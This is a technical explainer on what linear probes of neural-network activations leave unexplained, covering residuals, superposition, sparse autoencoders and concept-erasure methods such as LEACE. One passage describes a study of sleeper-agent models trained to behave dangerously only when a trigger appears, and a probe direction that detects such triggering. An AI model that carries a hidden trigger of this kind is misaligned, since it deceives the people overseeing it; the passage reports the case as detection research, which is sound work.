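# What a linear probe leaves unexplained

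## Linear probes and the different things they leave unexplained

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a property of an input from the internal state of a neural network. The property might be the year a book came out, the position of an object in a picture, or whether a sentence is true. Probes are easy to build because they require only a trained network, some labelled inputs and an ordinary regression. Their scores are often very high, but a score measures only how much of the property the probe accounts for. Most of the network's internal state may have nothing to do with that property, so a high score doesn't show that little about the state remains to be explained.

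Alain and Bengio (2016) gave probes their name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, but the practice is slightly older. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of research on the internals of trained networks, trace it to work on language from 2015 onwards. Alain and Bengio attached a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of an image-recognition network and trained each one to predict the class of the picture, without changing the network itself. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the probes' error rate fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 at the last layer they probed, with a drop at nearly every step. A later layer cannot hold more information about the photograph than an earlier one, since it has no other source, so the error fell because the information took a form that a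 linear model could use more easily. In their smaller experiment, on handwritten digits, the network's random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training, which shows that a low probe error need not be a result of training the network.

### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers for each input position, such as one word of a text. This vector is called the activation and is written h here. In one vision model discussed below, d is 768, and in large language models it is in the thousands.

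Most current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the activation after layer ℓ as

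h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention update. Unrolling the formula gives the input's initial vector plus everything that the modules have added since. This running total is the residual stream.

The term "residual stream" goes back to image networks such as ResNet-50, whose layers, as Alain and Bengio describe them, essentially turn x into x + r(x). Such a layer has to learn only r(x), the difference between its input and output, and "residual" refers to that difference. The residual stream is the main channel through which a transformer's layers pass information to one another. The name is confusing in a discussion of what probes leave unexplained, because it has nothing to do with a statistical residual, the part of the data left over from a fit.

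### Probes for numbers and for classes

For a numerical label y, a linear probe computes

ŷ = w·h + b,

where b is a constant and w is a vector of d weights, the probe direction. Fitting means choosing w and b to make the squared error small on labelled examples, usually with a penalty on large weights. For a label with several classes, w becomes a matrix with one row per class, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. A yes-or-no label needs only a single direction and a threshold. The network stays frozen throughout.

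R² is the usual score for numerical labels:

R² = 1 − E[(y − ŷ)²] / Var(y).

R² is the share of the label's variance that the probe's predictions account for. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that always guesses the average has an R² of 0. The simplest score for classes is accuracy, the share of inputs that the probe classifies correctly. A useless probe can have high accuracy when one class is rare. If 1% of the inputs are harmful, a probe that labels every input harmless is 99% accurate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that problem and needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher probe score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

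The variance of the activation appears in none of these scores. Everything in them is about the label.

### What a good score shows

A good score on new data shows that a linear model can read the property, or something closely correlated with it, from the activation, which is useful in itself. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave dangerously only once a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues asked the model questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, recorded the activations for the answers yes and no, and used the difference between the two averages as their detector direction. Scoring new inputs along that direction separated triggered from untriggered ones with an AUROC above 0.99, although the fitting examples had contained neither the trigger nor the harmful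 behaviour. They explain that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them.

Later layers may never use the information that a probe finds, which could be left over from an earlier step. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, therefore separate two claims that much of the literature conflates. One is that a representation has formed, which a probe can test. The other is that the rest of the network uses it to produce the output, which takes an intervention to test. In practice, a probe can succeed where an intervention has little effect. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports probe accuracies between roughly 0.5 and 0.9 across four language models. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, accuracy was often reasonable, but the directions found had only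 weak control over the words the model predicted.

Even the claim that the network has formed a representation needs a baseline, because the label may be predictable from the input text alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) computes a "floor" for published probes, which is the score a classifier reaches using only surface features of the input. For probes that read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chat model, classifiers using counts of short word sequences in the conversation reached accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for the published probes. The conversations were role-played to reveal those attributes, so the probe scores don't show whether the model represents them. Probes for truth exceeded their floor by much more. A text classifier trained on comparisons between numbers was at chance (0.49) on Spanish–English translations, where the published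 probes reached 0.97.

### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The success of linear probes has encouraged the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks store features, meaning properties of the input, as directions in activation space. An activation is then roughly a sum h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is the fixed direction of one feature and each α is that feature's strength on the current input. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all features and is probably false, since Lee and colleagues list counterexamples such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version covers only some features. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the transformer architecture favors storing features as directions, because the output layer and parts of the attention modules apply linear maps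 to the residual stream and can only use information that a linear map can extract. They tested this by replacing the linear output layer of a small transformer with an MLP and training the model on modular division. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some other runs the network learned a solution with linear structure, and the probe succeeded.

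In superposition, a network stores more features than its representation has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up interference from others. This can still work well if few features are active at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two independent features f₁ and f₂ are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A simple nonlinear decoder outputs f₁ = 1 when h is positive and f₂ = 1 when h is negative. It errs only when both features are on, so its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 at p = 0.01. The best linear probe for either feature has an R² of exactly 0.5, however rare the features are. A mediocre probe score therefore does not show that a feature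 is missing. That large language models use superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find feature directions without any labels. It is a small network that researchers train on a great many activations from one place in a larger network. Its encoder turns each activation into a long list of coefficients, z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in), where the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz, usually plus a constant, where each column of D is one direction in a learned dictionary with many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Training minimises

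E[‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|].

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the coefficients so that only a few are nonzero for any one input. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one understandable feature. Reconstruction is never perfect, and a separate body of research covers the part that is lost.

Steering, one of two interventions that recur in this field, means deliberately changing an activation and observing how the output changes. In the simplest form, the researcher adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where v may be a probe direction or the difference between two average activations. Other forms move the activation along a curved path. If the output shifts towards the property v is meant to represent as α grows, that is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, though adding v may also disturb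 other features.

In ablation, a researcher deletes a component of the activation, or replaces it with its average over many inputs, and checks whether the network's performance drops. A drop is evidence that the network relied on the component. If performance doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence that the network didn't rely on it, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

### Four residuals

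At least four different quantities could be called what a probe or a dictionary "leaves unexplained". Let μ be the average activation, ȳ the average label, and u the probe direction w scaled to length one.

| Name | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction residual | y − ŷ | On which inputs does the probe miss the label, and by how much? |
| Unread component | h − (u·h)u | What could change in the activation without changing the probe's output? |
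| Label-removed activation | h − μ − a(y − ȳ), where a = Cov(h, y)/Var(y) | What in the activation does not rise and fall in a straight line with the label? |
| Reconstruction residual | h − ĥ | What does the autoencoder's dictionary fail to rebuild? |

The prediction residual is a number in the units of the label, such as years. The other three are vectors with as many entries as the activation. Somebody who says that a probe has "almost no residual" can only mean the prediction residual, and we learn nothing about the vectors from the remark.

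Every linear probe leaves an unread component, however well it performs. A probe with one direction responds to one dimension of h and is unaffected by the remaining d − 1. Saurez and colleagues make the same split, writing an activation as a multiple of a feature's direction plus a perpendicular remainder that holds the other features.

The unread component differs from the label-removed activation, though both sound like "the activation without the label". Suppose a two-dimensional activation is (y + n, n), where y is the label and n is an independent quantity with the same variance. The probe direction (1, −1) subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers y exactly. The unread component lies along (1, 1) with coefficient y/2 + n, so it still contains the label, and a new probe on this component alone would predict y with an R² of 0.2. The label-removed activation is (n, n), up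 to a constant, and contains no linear trace of y. Removing the direction that a probe reads can therefore leave some of the label behind, and methods for removing information from activations have to account for this.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, turn the label-removed activation into a score by running the regression backwards. They predict the activation from the labels and ask what share of the activation's variance the prediction accounts for:

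reverse R² = 1 − E‖label-removed activation‖² / E‖h − μ‖².

The formula has the same form as the ordinary R², but its denominator is the variance of the activation. The matching measure for an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is E‖h − ĥ‖² divided by the same E‖h − μ‖². The FVU does not use labels. The reconstruction residual depends on the network and the particular dictionary, and a low FVU does not guarantee that the reconstruction preserves a given property.

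### A hundred coordinates

Suppose an activation has 100 independent coordinates x₁, …, x₁₀₀, each with variance 1, and the label is the first coordinate, y = x₁. The best probe puts a weight of 1 on x₁ and 0 on the other 99. It predicts every label exactly, so the prediction residual is always zero and R² = 1.

The total variance of the activation is 100, and the variance along the probe direction is 1, so the probe reads 1% of the activation's variance. The unread component, x₂ to x₁₀₀, carries the other 99%. In this simple case, the label-removed activation consists of the same 99 coordinates, and the reverse R² is 0.01. The probe's success places no constraint on the reconstruction residual. An autoencoder that rebuilt x₁₁ to x₁₀₀ perfectly and dropped the first ten coordinates would have an FVU of only 10%, but it would have lost the label completely.

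The 1% figure depends on how the other 99 coordinates are scaled. If they are multiplied by a constant c, the share of variance that the probe reads becomes 1/(1 + 99c²), while its R² stays at 1. That share is 100% when c = 0 and about 0.01% when c = 10. A label score therefore puts no upper or lower bound on how much remains in the activation. It also doesn't show whether the remainder is noise, other features of the input, or something the network's behaviour depends on.

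Suppose the network stays the same, but the labels now come from human annotators who report x₁ plus an error of their own, which has variance 1 and is independent of the input. The label's variance is now 2. The best possible probe still reads x₁, but its R² drops to 0.5. Its prediction residuals are exactly the annotators' errors, so studying them would reveal nothing about the network. The activations and the unread component are unchanged. The label-removed activation does change. Its first entry is now half of x₁ minus half of the annotators' error, because subtracting a noisy label adds its noise to the vector.

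The superposed pair of features above also gave an R² of 0.5, so the two cases can't be distinguished by the score alone, but the errors for the superposed pair do carry information about the network. The best linear prediction of f₁ is p + h/2, so the residual is (f₁ + f₂)/2 − p, which is larger when the second feature is on. A researcher could discover f₂ by sorting the errors according to what the inputs have in common.

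What would help is knowing the best score that any method could reach from the full input. Garg calls this the ceiling and rescales a probe's score as

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In the noisy example, the ceiling is 0.5 and the floor, for surface features unrelated to x₁, is 0. The probe recovers everything available. Garg shows that the distinction also matters outside toy arithmetic. He trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, which requires them to infer how much the studies truly disagree. When he shifted the data so that random sampling error dominated, the probe's R² for the studies' total precision (on a log scale) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Most of that drop came from the data rather than from damage to the representation, because the ceiling, which he could compute exactly, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's score as a share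 of the ceiling rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. For most properties of real text, nobody can compute the ceiling, and Garg set it to 1 for the published language-model probes he re-examined.

### The same gap in trained networks

The example with a hundred coordinates is invented, but trained networks show the same pattern. Kutluozen and colleagues drew simple scenes with four people and two animals and gave them to DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. Linear probes recovered the figures' 12 position coordinates with an average R² of 0.88. In the reverse regression, which predicts activations from positions, the 12 coordinates together accounted for only 18% of the activations' variance.

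The 18% is out of a maximum below 100%, because 12 labels can explain at most as much variance as the activation's 12 strongest directions carry. In one of the two drawing styles, that maximum was 61%, and the positions explained 21%, about a third of it. In the hundred-coordinate example, the maximum for a single label is 1%, and the label reaches it. A small share may only mean that the network represents many things besides the one under study, as a general-purpose network should. Results from the DINOv3 family fit this reading: from the smallest to the largest of the three models that Kutluozen and colleagues tested, the probes' R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

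Their cleanest evidence comes from a simulation. They passed two random numbers through a fixed random transformation, fed the result into small networks with 1,024 outputs, and then probed for the two numbers. A network trained to report the numbers under a strong penalty on large weights had an R² of 1.000 and a reverse R² of 0.99. Without the penalty, the R² was still 1.000, but the reverse R² was 0.78. An untrained network with random weights also had an R² of about 1, but its reverse R² was about 0.2. The probe scores alone would not have distinguished the three networks. Since the networks' inputs depended only on the two numbers, the 80% of variance left over in the random network must have consisted of nonlinear functions of those numbers, along directions that the probe did not read.

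## Patterns in a probe's prediction errors

R² depends on the average of a probe's squared errors, not on which inputs produce them. A probe that is slightly off on every input can have the same R² as one that is right on almost all inputs and badly wrong on a few. Plotting the residual, y − ŷ, for each input is an easy way to tell the two apart.

### Anscombe's quartet

The statistician Francis Anscombe published the classic demonstration in 1973. In the article's opening, reprinted by the University of Waterloo, he objects to the notion that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough". He constructed four data sets of eleven points each. *An EDA/Graphics Example*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, gives almost the same best-fit line (y = 3 + 0.5x), residual standard deviation (about 1.24) and correlation (about 0.82) for all four, so R² is about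 0.67 each time.

The residuals differ greatly across the four sets. In the first, they scatter without a pattern. In the second, the points lie on a parabola, so the residuals form a smooth arch, rising from −1.90 at x = 4 to 1.27 at x = 9 and falling back to −1.90 at x = 14. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line, but an outlier tilts the fitted line away from them. The outlier's residual is 3.24, and the other ten residuals decrease steadily as x increases. In the fourth, ten points share x = 8 and the last has x = 19. That last point determines the slope by itself, and its residual is zero. A small error can therefore occur simply because the input had a lot of influence on the fit.

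### Reading a residual plot

Prediction errors are usually plotted against the predictions. According to Penn State's *SLR Model Assumptions*, this plot can be used to detect non-linearity, unequal error variances and outliers. For a probe, the plot should use examples that were not in the training set. An activation often has more entries than there are training examples, and an unpenalised probe can then fit every training label exactly, even if the labels are random, leaving no training errors to plot.

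Plotting the residual against the true label is also useful, but that plot tilts even when nothing is wrong. On its training data, an unpenalised least-squares probe has residuals that are uncorrelated with its predictions, and it follows that

slope of residual on label = Cov(y − ŷ, y) / Var(y) = 1 − R².

With an R² of 0.6, the slope of the residuals (label minus prediction) against the labels is 0.4, so the probe tends to overestimate low labels and underestimate high ones. Only departures from this linear trend are informative.

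Most shapes have an interesting explanation and a duller one:

| Shape | What it may mean | Duller explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | The network represents the quantity along a bent path (curved representations come up later) | The label is on an awkward scale, such as raw values instead of logarithms |
| Jump | The network handles inputs differently on either side of some value, such as where numbers gain a digit | The annotators' rules change at that value |
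| Bands | Errors come in a few fixed sizes, such as multiples of 10 | Whole-number labels always give slanted bands when the horizontal axis is the prediction |
| Uneven spread | The activation carries the quantity more precisely in one range than in another | Labels are noisier, or examples scarcer, in part of the range |
| Separate groups | Errors depend on some other property of the input | Labels come from several sources with different standards |

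The third option is to plot the errors against a known variable that the model left out. Lecture notes from TU Graz use the example of predicting salary from years of education. If the errors rise with years in the current job, a better model would include both variables.

An unpenalised least-squares probe leaves training errors that are uncorrelated with every entry of the activation, and so with every linear function of it. If the errors still rise with text length, either the part of text length that matters isn't linearly readable at that layer, or a penalty or a shortage of data kept the probe from using it. The superposed pair of features in the previous section is an example of the first case, because no linear probe can fully read the second feature, yet the errors depend on it.

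### Testing for lack of fit

A lack-of-fit test replaces the judgement by eye with a number. It needs several observations with exactly the same predictor values. Let yᵢⱼ be the j-th label observed at the i-th distinct predictor value, ȳᵢ the average of the nᵢ labels there, and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. For a least-squares fit, the squared errors split into two parts:

Σ(yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢ)² = Σ(yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² + Σ nᵢ(ȳᵢ − ŷᵢ)².

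The first part is pure error, which no function of these predictors could remove. The second is lack of fit, which a better-shaped function could. With N observations, m distinct predictor values and p fitted parameters, the test statistic is

F = [lack of fit / (m − p)] / [pure error / (N − m)].

If the model has the right shape, both bracketed quantities estimate the same random variation, and F is usually near 1. According to NIST, a model-dependent estimate larger than the other suggests that terms are missing from the model or misspecified.

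Suppose the labels are 0 and 2 at x = 0, 5 and 7 at x = 1, and 0 and 2 again at x = 2. The best line is flat at 8/3. The sum of squares for pure error is 6 with three degrees of freedom, and for lack of fit it is 33.3 with one, so F is 33.3 / (6/3) = 16.7. The 5% threshold is about 10.1, so the test rejects the straight line.

The statistics program JMP omits the lack-of-fit test when no predictor values repeat, or when the model has as many parameters as there are distinct predictor values. This rules out all four of Anscombe's data sets. The first three have no repeated predictor values, and the fourth has only two distinct ones, so a line with two parameters can always pass through the mean response at each.

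Probes usually have the same problem, because different texts almost never produce identical activations. One workaround is to sort new inputs into narrow bins by the probe's prediction and compare the average label in each bin with the average prediction. This can reveal a curve or a jump, but it can't show that the probe has extracted all the available information. Inputs in the same bin may differ in the part of the activation the probe doesn't read, so what looks like pure error may be information that a different probe could use.

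### Two groups and a high score

Suppose the labels fall into two equally common groups with means 0 and 10, and the variance within each group is 1. The total variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between their means, or 1 + 25 = 26. A probe that reads only the group predicts 0 or 10. Its error variance is 1, so

R² = 1 − 1/26 = 25/26 ≈ 0.96.

The probe does not capture order within a group. Plotted against the true label, its residuals form two lines of slope 1, one for each group, crossing zero at labels 0 and 10. Scoring each group separately gives an R² of 0.

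Any probe with an overall R² of 25/26 has an R² of 0 when averaged over the two groups, because its average squared error is 1, which equals the variance within a group. A second probe that reads y plus independent noise with variance 1.04 has these same scores, but its predictions have a correlation of 0.70 with the labels within each group. If the labels and noise are normally distributed, it orders two members of the same group correctly about 75% of the time. The first probe gives them the same prediction, so it can order them no better than chance. Scoring order or correlation within groups is therefore better than recomputing R² alone.

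*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) provides a real example of this problem. The study gave three language models 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each number length from two to ten digits, and trained penalised linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. R² was high at every layer, but a probe that predicted from length alone would have an R² of about 0.99, because neighbouring lengths differ by about 3.3 on this scale, while numbers of the same length have a standard deviation of only about 0.85.

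In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe predicted nearly the same value for all numbers of the same length, so its predictions formed horizontal lines when plotted against the true values. By layer 10 the predictions followed the true values closely, but fewer than half came within 1% of the true value at any layer. As a control, Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict a random number that had the same length as the number in the problem but did not appear in it. Those probes did worse, so the activations carry information about a number's value beyond its length.

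### Errors that fall digit by digit

A language model's own wrong answers can also have a pattern, and research on how models represent digits began with those answers rather than with probe errors. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 addition problems with seven numbers each. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the correct answer is 833, such a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. When there were four to eight numbers to add, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit. If the model added noisy magnitudes, the errors should cluster around the true value.

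A missed carry would also cause an error of exactly 10 or 100, however the model stores numbers. But the second task involves no carrying. The model had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, and it was right 94% of the time when they differed in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. A model that compared magnitudes should have been least accurate when the numbers differed in the units, where the gap is smallest.

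Levy and Geva then trained probes that read each digit separately as an angle on a circle. On held-out numbers, these probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, while a circular probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. When they edited the activation to add 5 to one digit, the model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with under 1% for a linear edit. The model therefore uses the digits to some extent, though it may also represent the number in other ways.

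Later work confirms that models make digit-like errors, but it also points to causes other than how the models store numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Most errors were either wrong carries in borderline cases or misalignments, where the model shifted one number sideways by a few places. Together they accounted for 88% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 63% for GPT-5 and 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 reads digits in chunks of three and was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, so some of the pattern probably comes from how the software splits up the text.

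Errors can also come from training a probe to predict a digit in the wrong form. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried to read the hundreds digit of a sum from Gemma 2 2B. A regression that treated the digit as a quantity from 0 to 9 failed at every layer, while a circular probe, an MLP and a logistic regression all reached about 92% in the last few layers. Logistic regression is also linear, but it has a separate direction for each digit value. The digit was therefore linearly readable in those layers, but not along a single direction with 0 to 9 in order.

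A probe's individual errors can be worth investigating because they may point to flaws in the model. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe from sine waves to read the numbers 0 to 999 from models' input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each piece of text before its first layer. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. When they adjusted those four vectors until the probe read them correctly, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. But the probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B even though that model answered 99.95% of additions correctly, so the probe's assumptions were at fault there.

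The sine-wave pattern also appears beyond input embeddings. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested similar probes on numbers in ordinary sentences, at every layer of six models, and most accuracies were above 90%. The activations still depend strongly on magnitude. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that differences between numbers' logarithms explain 55–63% of the variance in the distances between their activations, compared with 8–15% for differences in digit count.

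### Language-proficiency probes on new corpora

Residuals can also show that a probe fails on new data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. They used 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages, labelled on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2, with the top two levels merged. The activations came from seven embedding models, networks that turn a text into a single vector. They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large misses more than small ones.

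On held-out essays from the corpora they were trained on, the probes averaged 0.587. When the researchers left a whole corpus out of training and tested on it, the average was 0.379. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length scored 0.446 and 0.336 on the same two tests, so most of the probes' advantage over it disappeared on unseen corpora.

A linear regression on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a fairly narrow spread of errors on familiar corpora at every layer. On new corpora, the errors spread out rapidly from about layer 27 of 35, and many predictions fell outside the scale.

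Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of the corpora, such as topic and language, rather than proficiency in general. Their table of labels makes this plausible. Only 2 of the 806 Italian essays are above level B1, and only 1 of the 488 essays in one English corpus is below it. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, the corpus alone accounts for about 17% of the variance in level. This is a weaker version of the two-group problem, which testing within each corpus would help to reveal. The spread of the errors is not enough to tell which feature was responsible, because language, topic and rating method all differ between corpora.

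### Errors that have little to do with the network

Some errors come from the labels. One of the Portuguese corpora labels each essay with the level of the course the student attended, so a weak essay by an advanced student is labeled advanced. A probe that correctly predicted the level of the writing itself would have a large residual on that essay.

Regularisation also leaves a pattern in the errors, because a penalty on large weights tends to pull predictions towards the average. If it shrinks their distance from the average by 20%, the training residuals rise with the prediction at a slope of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, even if the relationship is linear. Stopping training early can have a similar effect. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that when labels have a large average, gradient descent adjusts the probe's constant term too slowly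 to absorb it. The average residual then stays large, and the weights partly fit the average instead of the differences between inputs. Subtracting the average from both the activations and the labels before training avoids this.

Too little data can make a property seem absent even when a probe can detect it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.70 for a gender information probe on a realistic corpus, where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute. On a sample of 100 sentences with even fewer mentions of demographic attributes, the same probe on the same model scored 0.55, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

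The opposite difficulty arises when a probe makes no errors. In the best layer of Mistral 7B, the digit probes of Levy and Geva read all 200 held-out numbers correctly. These probes round each angle to the nearest digit, which hides small errors in the angles. Plotting the angles before rounding would show how close each one came to giving the wrong digit. In the example with a hundred coordinates, the probe does no rounding and the residuals are all zero, so a plot of them would look the same whatever the other 99 coordinates contained.

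## Searching the activations after removing what the probe reads

When a probe makes no errors, its residual plot is empty, but most of the activation is still unexamined. To examine the rest, researchers remove the probed property from the activations and look for structure in what remains. Some removal methods leave behind part of the property, which researchers can mistake for a new finding, while others also remove a lot of unrelated information.

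### The steps

1. Split the inputs into a training set and a held-out set. Fit the removal and every later model on the training set, and report results only for the held-out set.
2. Remove the property from the activations by one of the methods described below.
3. Train a new linear probe for the same property on the remainder. If its held-out R² is clearly above zero, the removal has failed.
4. Measure how much of the activation's original variance is left.
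5. Search the remainder. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which it varies most. Clustering groups inputs with similar remainders. A second probe tests for another named property, and a newly trained sparse autoencoder can suggest directions for which nobody has labels.
6. Repeat the search with shuffled labels, to see what it turns up when there is nothing to find.

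Step 4 is easy to forget. If the remainder holds 1% of the activation's variance and its first principal component accounts for 90% of that, the component accounts for only 0.9% of the activation's variance. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) applies the same caution to the deviations left after subtracting each SAE feature's average effect on a model's output. It treats a pattern in these deviations as meaningful only if they are large enough to matter.

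### Why deleting the probe direction is not enough

In the small example from the first section, the activation was x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, with independent y and n of variance 1. After the direction of the perfect probe, x₁ − x₂, was deleted, a second probe could still predict the label y with an R² of 0.2. Regressing the activation on the label instead left a residual of (n, n), which doesn't depend on y. Someone who ran PCA after deleting the probe direction would find one component, partly correlated with the label, and might mistake it for a new feature.

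The two methods differ because one removes the probe's weights, w = (1, −1), which the probe uses to compute the label from the activation, while the other removes the encoding pattern, a = (1, 0), which is how the activation changes when the label changes. The entry x₂ is unrelated to the label, but it gets a large weight because the probe uses it to cancel the noise in x₁.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues wrote the standard account of this distinction for brain imaging, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). One of their examples is a surgeon who must decide where to remove brain tissue and needs to know where a function originates. Decoding weights could point the surgeon to a region like x₂. For an unpenalised least-squares probe, the weights can be converted into the pattern:

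a = Σw / Var(y),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation. Here Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so Σw = (1, 0), as expected. The conversion is now routine in neuroscience. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses it because raw weights often fall on sources with no relevant signal. With a penalised probe, it is safer to compute Cov(h, y)/Var(y) directly.

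### Iterative nullspace projection

If one projection leaves some of the label behind, an obvious remedy is to project again. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a method called iterative nullspace projection. The null space of a classifier is the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. For a classifier with a single direction u of length one, the matrix

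P₀ = I − uuᵀ

projects an activation onto that null space. The method trains a classifier on h, then another on P₀h, then another on P₁P₀h, and continues until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common class. The final projection is P = Pₘ ⋯ P₁P₀.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the directions found in different rounds are perpendicular and that P projects onto the intersection of all the null spaces. Every classifier trained in those rounds therefore becomes useless after the projection. The proof doesn't cover new classifiers, so the claim that the property is gone depends on the last classifier's failure.

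They tested the method on vectors for 7,500 words with a strong male association, 7,500 with a strong female association and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, which they had expected because the method targets only linear classifiers.

The greater danger in searching the remainder is that the method removes too much. In the two-dimensional example, the first round deletes the direction (1, −1) and the second deletes (1, 1), which leaves nothing. These deletions also remove the noise n, although it was independent of the label and the search should have found it.

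The same thing happens on a larger scale in BERT, an older language model. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces an alternative method, reports that 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and a classifier could still tell parts of speech apart better than chance. Removing a single well-chosen direction is often enough. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one projection based on the class averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

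### LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated training with a formula. It rests on an equivalence for class labels. The following conditions are either all true or all false:

- Every class has the same average activation.
- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with every class label.
- No linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss, a family that includes the usual training losses for linear probes.

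A linear map P meets these conditions exactly when PΣ_hy = 0, where Σ_hy is the covariance between the activations and the labels. For a single label, Σ_hy is a constant times the encoding pattern, so P has to remove the pattern's direction. Removing the direction of the probe's weights does this only when the two directions are parallel.

Many maps satisfy the condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least in mean square:

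r(h) = h − T⁺ΠT(h − μ).

The matrix T whitens the activation, which means that it rescales and rotates it until every direction has variance 1. Π projects onto the directions that are correlated with the labels after whitening, and T⁺ undoes the whitening. For a single numerical label the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − a(ŷ − ȳ)/R²,

where ŷ is the prediction of the best linear probe and R² is that probe's score. Regression on the label subtracts a(y − ȳ) instead. If the probe is perfect, the two results are identical. Otherwise LEACE changes the activation more, by a factor of 1/R² in mean square, because it has to work from the activation alone. In return, it needs no labels for new inputs.

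| Method | What it leaves of (y + n, n) | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the probe direction | (y/2 + n, y/2 + n) | This probe's output is constant |
| Iterative nullspace projection | (0, 0) | The output of every probe trained along the way is constant |
| Delete the encoding pattern | (0, n) | Zero covariance with the label |
| Regression on the label | (n, n) | Zero covariance, with the smallest change possible when labels are available |
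| LEACE | (n, n) | Zero covariance, with the smallest change possible for a linear map plus a constant |

To erase information about 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations. In another test, on short biographies, linear classifiers predicted gender no better than chance after LEACE, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Most of the other information therefore remained to be searched.

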